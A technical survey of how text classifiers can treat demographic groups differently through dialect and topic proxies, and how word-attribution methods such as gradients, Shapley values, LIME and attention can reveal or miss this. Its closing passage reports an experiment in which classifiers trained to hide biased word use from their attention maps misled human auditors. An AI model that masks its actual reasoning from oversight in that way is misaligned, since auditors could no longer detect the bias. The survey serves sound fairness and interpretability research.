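# Group bias in text classifiers without protected words, and word attributions as evidence of it

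## How a text classifier can treat groups differently without protected words

A text classifier assigns each piece of text one of a fixed set of labels. A spam filter uses two labels, a news sorter a handful, and a recruiting tool that infers people's occupations from their biographies a few dozen. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, lists content moderation, customer-support triage and fraud detection among the current uses. Large language models can classify text from a written instruction, but smaller models trained for a single task remain common because they cost much less to run. On four English benchmarks, Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, found small trained models about as accurate as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and often more so, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost. *State of the Art in Text Classification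 for South Slavic Languages* (2025) reports more mixed results, with most language models matching or beating the smaller models on sentiment but doing worse on genre and topic. Newer language models may well have closed that gap, but the difference in price will probably last longer.

A disparity is a measured difference between groups of people in a classifier's outputs or errors. Disparities can occur even in texts without protected terms, which are words such as "Muslim", "she" or "Mr" that name or directly mark a protected group. Dialect, spelling, topic and tone vary with who wrote a text and whom it describes, so many ordinary words are identity-linked, meaning that their frequency differs between groups, whether or not they name one. An identity-linked feature is a proxy if the classifier's output comes to depend on group membership through it. Researchers often look for proxies with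 attributions, which are scores for how much each word contributed to a prediction. What these scores can prove depends on how the disparity arises.

### From words to a label

The neural classifiers in this literature all first replace each word (or piece of a word) with a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. They differ in how they combine the vectors.

A convolutional network slides small pattern detectors, called filters, along the text. In *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014), each filter covers a window of h neighbouring words. At position i it produces c(i) = f(w · x(i) + b), where x(i) is the vectors of the h words joined end to end, w is the filter's weights, b is a constant and f is a simple non-linear function. The network keeps only each filter's largest c(i) in the whole text, which is the strength of its best match. Kim used 100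 filters for each of three window sizes (three, four and five words), and a final layer turned the 300 resulting numbers into a probability for each label. *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015) describes the filters as learning to pick out informative short word sequences. Because only the best match counts, one unusual spelling in a long post can determine a filter's output by itself.

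A recurrent network instead processes the words in order and passes a vector, called the state, from each word to the next. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues built one in *Bias in Bios* (2019) to predict occupations from biographies. The state after word t is h(t) = GRU(e(t), h(t−1)), where e(t) is the word's embedding and GRU, or "gated recurrent unit", is a formula with learned gates that control how much of the old state is kept. The network also processes the words in reverse and joins the two states at each word. It then gives the words weights that sum to one, uses them to average the joined states, and converts the result into probabilities for 28 occupations. According to *Deep Learning Based Text Classification* (2020), recurrent models are meant to capture dependencies between words and the structure of a text, while convolutional models are meant to recognise key phrases.

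In a transformer, each layer recomputes every word's vector as a mixture of the vectors of all the words in the text, in proportions that depend on those vectors. After a few layers, the vector for "cold" in "cold case" no longer resembles the one in "cold beer". *BERT* (2018) introduced the best-known transformer for this kind of work. Its developers first trained it on unlabelled text to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides, then trained all its weights further on a labelled task, a step called fine-tuning. To get a label, one puts a special marker at the front of the text and attaches a linear layer to the marker's final vector, as Valdes Gonzalez did for several models of the BERT family.

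None of these designs takes the group as an input. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the labelled examples. If a spelling happens to accompany a label in those examples, using it to predict that label reduces errors, just as using an insult or a compliment does.

### Named, described or writing

Discussions of bias in text often fail to distinguish between text that names a group, text that describes a member of the group, and text written by a member of the group.

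*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives the best-known example of naming. Early classifiers trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments in the training data but only 0.5% of comments overall, and the convolutional network had too few harmless examples of the word to learn to distinguish them from toxic ones.

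Biographies are the usual example of description. A woman's biography can omit "she" and her first name but still describe a career and use vocabulary more typical of women's biographies than of men's.

*The Authors Matter* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2021) gives two short texts whose writers are both looking forward to visiting a friend's new home. The white American writes "Yes" and "going", and the African American writes "Yup" and "goin". Liu and colleagues' convolutional classifier labelled the first text positive and the second negative, though both are plainly cheerful. They call bias towards groups that a text names "explicit" and bias towards the groups that authors belong to "implicit". This scheme has no obvious place for bias towards a person whom a text describes without naming their group.

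The word "implicit" is confusing here because researchers use it in different senses. In psychology, an implicit bias is an attitude that affects a person's judgement without that person noticing. De-Arteaga and colleagues use the phrase in this sense when they discuss why employers hide names from recruiters. Liu and colleagues use it to mean only that the group information is in the style of the text and no word states it, so a classifier can have an implicit bias without having attitudes. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) summarises work by Bai and colleagues that applies the term to language models that do well on tests with blatant cues but still show stereotyped associations on subtler ones.

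The distinction between the cases matters because a result for one may not carry over to another. Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, separated the gender of the person a text is about, the person it addresses and the person speaking, and trained a classifier for each. The speaker classifier was right 78% of the time about the speaker's gender, but only 47% of the time about the gender of the person being spoken about. Some of the drop must come from the training data, since the speaker classifier was trained on restaurant reviews and dialogue, and the classifier for the person spoken about was trained on encyclopedia-style text. The drop is still evidence against treating gendered language as a single thing. With race, the results can even be opposite. Hofmann and colleagues, as Haq and Saldías recount, found that language models described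 African Americans in comparatively positive terms when a prompt named the race, but made negative judgements when only the dialect implied it.

A single text can belong to all three cases. "I am a gay man" names a group, describes a member of it and was presumably written by one. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not be sure who had written the biographies they studied, so the difference they measured may come partly from how women write about themselves and partly from how others write about women.

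When a post names a group, researchers can replace "gay" with "straight" and check whether the prediction changes. They can't run this test when the author's dialect is the only clue to the group, because there is no such word to replace. They also need to know which group the author belongs to. Some datasets record this, and others rely on software that infers dialect. In *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022) regard inferred dialect as a risky stand-in for race because the software may have learned the same stereotypes as the classifier being tested.

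### How to measure a disparity

Write Y for the true label (1 for positive, 0 for negative), Ŷ for the prediction and G for the group, A or B. "Positive" here means whichever label the classifier is looking for, which in moderation is usually "toxic". Four measures recur:

- False positive rate difference: |P(Ŷ=1 | Y=0, G=A) − P(Ŷ=1 | Y=0, G=B)|
- False negative rate difference: |P(Ŷ=0 | Y=1, G=A) − P(Ŷ=0 | Y=1, G=B)|
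- Demographic parity difference (DPD): |P(Ŷ=1 | G=A) − P(Ŷ=1 | G=B)|
- TPR gap for label y: P(Ŷ=y | Y=y, G=A) − P(Ŷ=y | Y=y, G=B)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of true cases that the classifier gets right. De-Arteaga and colleagues compute the TPR gap separately for each occupation and keep its sign, so a negative gap for women means the classifier misses a larger share of the women in that job than of the men. With only two labels, the size of the TPR gap for the positive label equals the false negative rate difference. Dixon and colleagues' "false positive equality difference" adds up the distances between each identity term's error rate and the overall rate, across all the identity terms in their test. Liu and colleagues use nearly the same name for the plain two-group difference above, so the two papers' figures are not comparable.

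A classifier satisfies equalized odds if both error rates are the same in the two groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed this condition partly out of dissatisfaction with demographic parity, and a little algebra shows why. If p(g) is the share of group g that is truly positive, then

P(Ŷ=1 | G=g) = TPR(g) × p(g) + FPR(g) × (1 − p(g)),

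where FPR is the false positive rate and TPR refers to the positive label. When the two groups have identical error rates, the DPD is |TPR − FPR| × |p(A) − p(B)|. A perfect classifier, with a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0, therefore has a DPD of 0.6 if 80% of one group and 20% of the other are truly positive. The DPD can also be zero when it shouldn't be. Suppose half of each group is positive, and the classifier has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 for A, but 0.7 and 0.3 for B. It calls half of each group positive, so the DPD vanishes, and yet it makes three times as many mistakes on B. The DPD of a classifier is easiest to interpret when the test labels are equally spread in both groups, and even then it needs the error rates beside it.

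The choice of criterion also depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) consider a classifier whose predictions would never change if the group changed, along with whatever in the text the group influences. If the label causes the text, as when a reviewer's star rating shapes the review, such a classifier must satisfy equalized odds. If the text causes the label, as when a review attracts "helpful" votes, the classifier must instead satisfy demographic parity, provided that the sampling didn't itself link group and label.

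All of these measures require a yes-or-no prediction, but most classifiers produce a score, so someone has to choose a cut-off. Dixon and colleagues set it where false positive and false negative rates were equal on a general test set, and a different cut-off could give a different disparity. The standard measure that needs no cut-off is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. However, calculating the AUC separately for each group can fail to reveal bias. In a made-up case from the same paper, both toxic and harmless comments containing "short" get much higher scores than comments containing "tall" or "average". Toxic comments still mostly rank above harmless ones within each set, so each set has an AUC of 0.93. When the three sets are pooled, the AUC drops to 0.79 because harmless "short" comments outrank toxic comments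 from the other two sets. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) offers further measures that need no cut-off.

No formula determines whether a disparity is objectionable. Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019), in *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models*, compare a model's predictions with an ideal distribution that the user must specify, and treat bias as a property of a model in a given application. The same classifier may be biased on one platform and acceptable on another with different users.

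### A word that carries no information about the label

Disparities most often arise because labels are unevenly distributed across groups in the training data. Bayes' rule alone is enough to explain this effect.

Take two groups of equal size. In the training data 80% of A's texts are positive and 20% of B's. A marker word ("yup", say) occurs in 5% of A's texts and 30% of B's, whatever the label. Within either group the word is useless for predicting the label. Across the whole dataset, though, four-fifths of the positive texts come from A and four-fifths of the negative ones from B, so

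P(word | positive) = 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.10

P(word | negative) = 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.25

Seeing the marker word multiplies the odds of "positive" by 0.10/0.25 = 0.4. If the other words in a text put the odds at 2:1 in favour of "positive", the marker lowers them to 0.8:1, and a classifier with its cut-off at even odds labels the text "negative". If the marker is absent, the odds rise by a factor of 0.90/0.75 = 1.2, and the classifier labels the text "positive".

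Among truly positive texts whose other words leave them at 2:1, the classifier gets 30% of group B's wrong and 5% of group A's. Among truly negative texts at 2:1, the marker corrects the classification of 30% of B's but only 5% of A's. Group B therefore has more false negatives and group A has more false positives. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained classifiers on groups with label ratios of 4:1 and 1:4.

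A classifier that uses the marker makes fewer errors on the training data, on average, than one that ignores it. Knowing that a text came from group B would multiply the odds by 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and the marker gives the same information less reliably. Overall accuracy on similar data therefore won't reveal the proxy. The marker is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a reason for it. Using it lowers accuracy on data in which the groups' labels are distributed differently.

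A classifier can also exaggerate the difference between groups. If a second marker has the same frequencies as the first and is independent of it within each group, the correct factor for a text with both words is 0.020/0.0725, or about 0.28. A simple classifier that treats the words as separate evidence multiplies 0.4 by 0.4 and gets 0.16, a heavier penalty than knowing the author's group would justify. Shah and colleagues call this overamplification. In their image-caption example, 58% of the training captions with a person in a kitchen mentioned women, and the trained models predicted women 63% of the time.

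If half of each group's texts are positive, both probabilities are 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.175 and the factor is exactly 1. The word is still as unevenly distributed between the groups as before, but using it doesn't help the classifier fit the training labels. The same is true for any positive rate that both groups share.

Real data rarely have that property. Veitch and colleagues distinguish two sources of the imbalance. One is a common cause. For example, people who review books may be cheerier than people who review clothes, and books may also attract more "helpful" votes. The other is selection, as when a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews and horror films reach that number only if they are excellent. Selection strongly affects collections of abusive posts. According to Garg and colleagues, harmful posts make up at most about 3% of Twitter, so researchers search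 for them by keyword or by user instead of sampling at random. In one widely used collection, two authors wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets and a single author wrote about 99% of the racist ones, so a classifier trained on it could perform fairly well by learning those three people's writing styles.

### Annotators and embeddings

Labels can create the imbalance even when the groups behave identically. Suppose 20% of each group's posts are truly abusive, and the annotators (the people labelling the training data) catch every one but also mark 15% of B's harmless posts as abusive. The recorded rates are then 20% for A and 32% for B. If the marker word from the example above is no more frequent in the mislabelled posts than in B's other posts, it multiplies the odds of "abusive" by about 1.24. In practice, dialect is probably what misleads the annotators, which would make the factor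 larger. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises experiments in which Sap and colleagues found that annotators were less inclined to label a tweet offensive once they knew its likely dialect.

Unlike bias from uneven sampling, bias from this route can go undetected in testing because researchers usually take their test labels from the same annotators. A classifier that reproduced those annotators' labels perfectly would have a false positive rate difference of zero on the test set, because every harmless B post it flagged would be labeled abusive there too. Measured against correct labels, the difference would be 15 percentage points.

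Pretrained embeddings bring in associations from outside the labelled data. Developers train them on huge collections of ordinary text, and words that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors. These similarities may not suit the task. In the vectors Kim used, trained on 100 billion words of news, the nearest neighbour of "bad" was "good". Embeddings also pick up social patterns, which Shah and colleagues call semantic bias. They give the example of doctors, whom texts link to male pronouns more often than to female ones. What a classifier learns about one word also affects how it treats words with similar vectors. If training gives "goin" a negative weight and another dialect spelling has a similar vector, that spelling will probably lower predictions too, even if it never appeared in the labelled data. Checking the label balance of individual words won't reveal this effect.

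If a word has no pretrained vector, the classifier has to learn its meaning from the few labelled examples that contain it. Kim started such words from random vectors, which have no bias towards any group, but if the examples are mostly negative, the classifier learns to treat the word as negative. In his set of movie reviews, 2,317 of 18,765 distinct words (about 12%) had no pretrained vector. The share is presumably higher for dialect tweets.

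### When scrubbing is enough

The natural remedy is scrubbing, which means deleting a fixed list of protected terms from the texts before training or prediction. When De-Arteaga and colleagues removed the subject's first name and the words "he", "she", "her", "his", "him", "hers", "himself", "herself", "mr", "mrs" and "ms", gender gaps in their data shrank but did not disappear. They compare scrubbing to the curtain that hides candidates at orchestra auditions. The jury may still hear a candidate's shoes, which is why some orchestras also roll out a carpet. Hardt and colleagues likewise object to any policy of simply ignoring protected attributes, because other features usually encode them redundantly.

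One can state exactly what scrubbing would have to achieve. Let X′ be the text that remains. Scrubbing guarantees equal error rates if X′ is independent of the group given the label, that is, if for every possible text x and each label y

P(X′=x | Y=y, G=A) = P(X′=x | Y=y, G=B).

Because the prediction depends on X′ alone, the probability that a classifier calls a text from group g with true label y positive is the sum of P(X′=x | Y=y, G=g) over all the texts x that it calls positive. If every term is the same for A as for B, so is the sum, and both error rate differences are zero however the classifier works. If the equation fails for even one text, zero differences are no longer guaranteed, since a classifier that called only that text positive would treat the groups differently. Hardt and colleagues use the same reasoning to show that if a score is independent of the group given the label,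 so is any prediction derived from the score alone.

This condition is very demanding because it applies to whole texts, so matching the frequency of each word is not enough if combinations of words still differ. Men's and women's nursing biographies would have to mention surgery, patient support and diabetes equally often, in the same combinations and the same style. Dinan and colleagues counted words in Wikipedia biographies and found that "cooking" and "romantically" were among the most over-represented in women's biographies, and "presiding" and "oversee" in men's. No list of protected terms would include any of these words. A longer list would not easily account for context either, since "bag" can be a disparaging word for an elderly woman, but only after "old".

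A partial test is to train a second classifier to predict the group from scrubbed texts that all have the same label. If it beats chance on new texts with that label, the condition fails. If it doesn't, the condition may hold, or the second classifier may be too weak to detect the difference.

A failed test doesn't establish a disparity either. In the balanced version of the marker-word example, the remaining text contains a lot of information about the group, but that information doesn't help the classifier. Independence ensures that every possible classifier treats the groups equally, but a particular classifier may do so without it. Independence also doesn't ensure demographic parity, because the DPD stays above zero for any useful classifier when the groups' true rates differ.

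A classifier with equal error rates across groups can also make an individual text's predicted label depend on its group. For example, it could recognise groups A and B by dialect, then label A's texts positive if they end in a full stop and B's texts positive if they don't. If half of each group's texts end in a full stop, regardless of their true label, every error rate is 50% in both groups. Yet rewriting any text in the other group's dialect, with the same punctuation, would reverse its predicted label. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) proves that, in general, independence between prediction and group, given the true label, doesn't limit how often individual predictions would change if the group changed.

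Group measures can't show which words are responsible, either, because they depend only on the labels, the groups and the predictions. Hardt and colleagues showed that very different dependencies between features, group and outcome can produce the same labels, groups and predictions. A gap of 20 points could come from one dialect spelling or from many small differences in topic. To tell these apart, a researcher has to alter the texts or examine how the classifier computes its score.

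## How attribution methods score the words of a text

Some attribution methods remove words from a text and record how the classifier's output changes, while others work from the network's internal calculations. Both kinds give each token (a word or a piece of one) a score. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) describes these scores as central tools for fairness audits, but their use on text has been patchy. In *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models*, Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2022) searched the main archive of computational linguistics papers and found only a handful that applied explanation methods to social bias. Most of those dealt with hate speech and scored just a few example sentences.

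In the formulas below, a text has n tokens with embeddings x(1), …, x(n), and f(x) is the classifier's output for one label, such as "toxic".

### Gradients

The gradient g(i) lists how fast f changes as each number in the embedding x(i) changes. The simplest attribution is the length of this list, its L2 norm:

s(i) = ‖g(i)‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Computing the gradient norm for every word takes one forward and one backward run of the network, however long the text is. The norm measures sensitivity, meaning how much a very small change to a word's embedding could change the output. It is never negative, so it can't distinguish a word that pushes the output up from one that pushes it down.

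Gradient times input costs the same and keeps the sign:

s(i) = g(i) · x(i)

Gradient times input estimates how much the classifier's output would fall if a word's embedding shrank to zero, assuming the output changes linearly as the embedding shrinks. That assumption often fails. Once a post is obviously toxic, one more insult barely changes the predicted probability, so every gradient is close to zero even though the insults produced the prediction.

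Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, deals with this flattening by averaging the gradient along a path. The path runs from a baseline b, an input that stands for "no information", to the real text:

s(i) = (x(i) − b(i)) · ∫₀¹ g(i) at the point b + t(x − b) dt

The scores add up to f(x) − f(b), so they divide the difference in output between the text and the baseline among the words. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that if f(b) is near zero, the scores divide up the output itself. Software replaces the integral with an average over m points, which takes m forward and backward passes. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) states that 20 to 300 points are enough to come within 5% of the true value. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) compared 100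 points with 1,000 on text classifiers and mostly found little difference.

### Removing words

Occlusion, also called leave-one-out, compares the output with and without a word:

s(i) = f(x) − f(x without word i)

Leave-one-out attribution measures what a word adds when all the other words are present. For a text of n words, it takes n + 1 predictions and requires no access to the inside of the model.

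Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who cooperated to earn it. The Shapley value of a word is its average effect over every set S of the other words:

s(i) = (1/n) Σ [f(S with i) − f(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

Here |S| is the number of words in S, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The exact calculation needs a prediction for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of the text's words, which is more than a million for 20 words. Software therefore samples subsets or merges words into groups. When Kaeberlein and Alikanhi (2025) scored the words in American football fans' comments for *Reversing Causal Assumptions*, they merged some words but still had to leave out the longest comments.

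LIME also removes random sets of words, but it then fits a linear model to the results. If z(i) is 1 when word i is present and 0 when it is missing, LIME chooses the weights w that minimise

Σ π(z) [f(z) − w(0) − w(1)z(1) − … − w(n)z(n)]²

where the sum runs over the altered texts and π(z) is larger for those closer to the original. The attribution of word i is w(i), the slope of the best straight-line approximation near this text. The cost is one prediction per altered text. Bastings and colleagues used 100, 1,000 and 3,000 of them and gained little beyond 1,000.

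### Attention weights and learned explainers

Some classifiers, such as De-Arteaga and colleagues' recurrent network, already weight the words as part of making a prediction. An attention layer does this by computing a relevance score u(t) for each state h(t):

α(t) = exp(u(t)) / Σ exp(u(j)), and the label depends on Σ α(t)h(t).

The classifier already computes α(t) when it makes a prediction, so reading it off requires no extra computation. α(t) measures each state's share in the average, not the corresponding word's effect on the label.

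*Learning to Explain* (2018) introduces L2X, which trains two networks together. The first, a selector V, takes the whole text and keeps k words. The second, g, predicts the classifier's prediction Y from those words alone. Training maximises the average of log g(Y | the k words V keeps), which results in a small set of words from which someone could guess the classifier's prediction. Training takes a lot of computation, but afterwards each text needs only one quick run of the selector, so L2X becomes relatively more efficient as the dataset grows.

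The k words are supposed to carry the most information about the prediction. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that this interpretation holds only if both the classifier and the second network output exact conditional probabilities. Joint training can also let the selector encode the prediction in its choice of words. Because the selector receives the whole text, it could keep "the" whenever the classifier predicts "toxic" and "a" whenever it doesn't, and the second network would learn this code. The chosen words would then reproduce the predictions perfectly without having influenced the classifier.

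### Settings that change the scores

Two researchers can apply the same method to the same classifier and get different rankings because they chose different settings. With plain gradients, the main choice is how to turn the list g(i) into one number. Some papers take the mean of its entries, which lets positive and negative entries cancel. A gradient of (3, −3) has a mean of zero but a norm of about 4.2. Single dimensions of an embedding have no fixed meaning, so there is little reason to let their gradients cancel. Bastings and colleagues found the mean far worse than the norm at locating planted shortcuts in BERT.

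Another choice is whether f is a probability or a logit, the raw score that the classifier converts into a probability p. In a two-label classifier, the gradient of p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the logit. This factor is the same for every word in a text, so it doesn't affect how the gradient norm or gradient times input ranks the words. With integrated gradients, the factor varies along the path, which can change the ranking. Bastings and colleagues found that the choice made a noticeable difference only for integrated gradients. Adding up scores from many texts makes the choice matter for all these methods, because p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a text with p = 0.5 and about 0.01 for one with p = 0.99. Probability scores from texts the classifier is sure about therefore add little to the total. That may suit a study of labels that could easily flip, but it can hide a marker that occurs mainly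 in the texts with little weight.

The baseline for integrated gradients is usually a vector of zeros, or the embedding of a padding, masking or "unknown word" token. None of these is obviously right, and Bastings and colleagues found that for BERT the choice affected the results much more than the number of steps did. A researcher interested in dialect could instead use the same text with "going" in place of "goin" as the baseline. Every unchanged word then scores zero, and the scores of the respelled words add up to the effect of the respelling on the classifier's output.

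Methods that remove words also need a rule for what to leave in their place. Deletion brings a word's neighbours together, which gives a convolutional filter new windows to match. Masking keeps the positions but inserts a token that the classifier may not be trained to handle. BERT's mask token, for example, appears in pretraining but not in fine-tuning. Bastings and colleagues suspect that this is why LIME usually worked better with the "unknown word" token.

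BERT splits rare words into pieces. Some researchers average the scores of the pieces. In *Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection*, Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) kept the scores separate because they saw no clear evidence that the model treats the pieces as a unit. Dialect spellings are probably split more often than standard ones, so whether the scores are averaged may affect dialect spellings more.

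### Signed and unsigned scores

Attanasio and colleagues gave a BERT classifier the sentence "You are a smart woman", which it labelled misogynous. They scored the words with several methods, including sampling-and-occlusion, which averages the effect of occluding a word over varied surrounding words. Positive scores point towards "misogynous". The bottom row shows how much the predicted probability falls when the word is removed, and the other rows are rescaled.

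| Method | You | are | a | smart | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.17 | 0.18 | −0.09 | −0.35 | −0.20 |
| Shapley values (approximate) | 0.00 | −0.14 | −0.04 | −0.03 | 0.78 |
| Sampling-and-occlusion | 0.07 | −0.13 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Occlusion | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.48 |

In the gradient row, "smart" looks almost as important as "woman", although removing "smart" has practically no effect. Integrated gradients gives "woman" the wrong sign, judged by the effect of removing the word.

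The lack of a sign in gradient scores matters most when researchers compare groups. The same classifier gave "Ann is in the kitchen" a probability of 0.53 of being misogynous, and "David is in the kitchen" 0.14. The gradient scores of the two names were similar, at 0.25 and 0.19. Their Shapley values were 0.27 and −0.29, which is consistent with the difference between the predictions. But deleting "David" changed the probability by only 0.01, so someone using occlusion would have concluded that the name hardly mattered.

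Some attribution methods may appear to disagree only because one gives signed scores and the other unsigned ones. In a film review from Bastings and colleagues, the word "eastwood" ranked first by gradient norm and last by LIME and gradient times input. A word that pushes strongly against the label would rank first by unsigned score and last by signed score.

### From single texts to a ranking of words

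A score in one text is weak evidence about how a classifier treats a group, so researchers combine scores from many texts to rank words. Summing the scores can produce the opposite order from averaging them. A word that scores −0.05 in each of 1,000 texts has a total of −50 and a mean of −0.05, while a word that scores −0.5 in each of 20 texts has a total of −10 and a mean of −0.5. Positive and negative scores can also cancel. A word that scores 0.4 in half of its texts and −0.4 in the rest has a mean of zero but a mean absolute score of 0.4.

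Kaeberlein and Alikanhi ranked words by their median score, with a minimum of either 10 or 100 occurrences per word. With the lower threshold, LIME's list included "announcers" and "commentators", which led them to notice that fans of a winning team get defensive about criticism from outside. With the higher threshold, more of the list consisted of obvious words such as "terrible" and "worst". A threshold protects against chance results, but it could easily remove dialect spellings, which tend to be rare and variable.

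Averaging over a whole dataset can also hide a pattern that affects few texts. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, grouped the texts first. For each text, they recorded every word's largest absolute score, kept only the top five words and rescaled the result to a standard length. They then clustered the texts using these results. Among film reviews that BERT had classified as negative, the largest cluster, with 71% of the texts, had "terrible", "horrible" and "boring" among its top words. Another cluster, with 5%, had "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2", because its reviews included a rating such as "3 / 10" that revealed their label.

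None of these rankings measures a disparity, because they leave out how often each group uses a word. Suppose a word appears in 30% of group B's texts and 5% of group A's, and lowers the output by 0.2 in each text that contains it. It then lowers B's average output by 0.06 and A's by 0.01, a difference of 0.05. Comparing only mean scores would miss this difference, because the word's mean score in the texts that contain it is −0.2 for both groups.

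The ranking of words also depends on the attribution method. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026) compares integrated gradients with a form of Shapley values on a classifier that detects dementia from speech transcripts. Only 11 of the top 20 words by integrated gradients had the same sign under both methods, about as many as expected by chance.

### Two markers that do the same work

Methods can disagree even when the settings are sensible and the arithmetic is exact. Let a be 1 if a text contains "yup" and 0 if it doesn't, let b do the same for "goin", and suppose that the classifier's output is

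f = −(a + b − ab)

The output is 0 for a text with neither word and −1 for a text with one or both. Either marker lowers the output by 1, and adding the other has no further effect. For a text that contains both, with a baseline of zero, the scores are as follows:

- **Gradient:** the derivative with respect to a is −(1 − b), which is 0 when b = 1. The gradient norm and gradient times input are therefore 0 for both words.
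- **Occlusion:** f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = −1 − (−1) = 0, and likewise for b.
- **Integrated gradients:** along the path a = b = t, the derivative is −(1 − t). Its average from t = 0 to t = 1 is −0.5, so each word scores −0.5.
- **Shapley values:** a word contributes −1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, which averages to −0.5.
- **LIME:** each word scores −0.5 if all four combinations count equally, and −0.33 if the weight halves with each missing word.
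- **L2X with k = 1:** the selector keeps one of the two words and has no reason to prefer either.

The classifier relies on the pair of words, since removing both at once raises the output from −1 to 0. Someone who saw only the gradients or the occlusion scores might miss this and conclude that the classifier ignores dialect. The scores of −0.5 are also easy to misread, because removing just one word leaves the output unchanged rather than changing it by half a point.

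Real group markers are likely to behave like this. People who write "goin" are presumably more likely than others to write "yup", and Liu and colleagues' example of an African American author's text contains both. A convolutional network can produce the same effect if the two spellings trigger the same filter equally strongly, because the filter passes on only its best match and either word can supply it. Low occlusion scores for individual markers are therefore poor evidence that a classifier ignores the group. Removing all the suspected markers together, or rewriting the text in the other dialect, is a better test. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* states that integrated gradients doesn't address interactions between features either. Integrated gradients divides the credit for this pair equally, but the scores don't show that the words are substitutes.

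### Is attention an explanation?

Attention weights in recurrent models are harder to read as word scores because they apply to the model's states, not directly to words. In De-Arteaga and colleagues' network, the state at each word also contains information from the words before and after it. The state at "hospital" may therefore get a large weight because of a "she" three words earlier.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights identify the words that matter, mostly in LSTMs, a gated recurrent design similar to the GRU. They ranked the words of each text by attention and by gradient, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ was 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. In a simpler network that processed each word separately before averaging,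 it was about 0.65 on both. This difference is good evidence that mixing neighbouring words causes much of the disagreement between attention and gradients.

Jain and Wallace then kept the states fixed and changed the weights. In one negative review, the attention was concentrated on "waste", but shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output within 0.01, and the difference was often close to the maximum possible. They concluded that a highlighted word can't be the reason for a prediction if highlighting a quite different word would give the same prediction. The main exception was hospital notes on patients with diabetes, where a few telling words decide the label and changing the weights did change the output.

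Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set a weaker standard, asking only whether the weights rank the states correctly, regardless of which words the information came from. They set weights to zero, rescaled the rest and checked whether the predicted label changed. Removing the largest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, but in their main recurrent models, neither removal changed the label in at least 84% of texts. They suggest that the evidence is often spread over several sentences, any one of which would be enough for the prediction. This is the same problem as with the redundant markers.

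Another test removed states in order of importance until the label changed. In every model that mixed neighbouring words, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals than ranking by attention at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In models with no mixing, the two rankings did about equally well. Recurrent models could lose a large share of their states before the label changed, while convolutional models, which mix only nearby words, changed it much sooner.

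Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's weak correlations but not their experiments with altered weights. They argued that a network learns its attention together with its other layers, so weights inserted afterwards don't belong to any trained model. Choosing the weights separately for each text also leaves so much freedom that success is unsurprising. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole networks to match the original's predictions with different attention. This worked, but for the same change in predictions, the weights usually differed less from the original's than Jain and Wallace's had.

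They then gave the weights to a simple network that processes each word without its context. On film reviews, its F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversarial ones. The original weights therefore contained information about which words are useful for the task, but this does not show that the original network used those words.

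Attention may contribute little to some of these classifiers. On one news dataset, Wiegreffe and Pinter's network scored 0.964 with learned attention and 0.960 with equal weights. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) also found that learned attention made no substantial difference in text classification, but warned against generalising this result to tasks such as translation.

Much of the dispute depends on what an explanation is for. An attribution is plausible if it looks sensible to people, and faithful if it reflects what the model used. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention can offer one explanation among several, which may be enough for someone who wants a plausible story. It isn't enough for a bias audit, because one of the other explanations might include "she". *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which Pruthi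 and colleagues trained classifiers on gender-biased data and penalised attention to words such as pronouns. The classifiers still used those words, but the attention maps no longer showed them, and people who looked at the maps thought the classifiers were unbiased.

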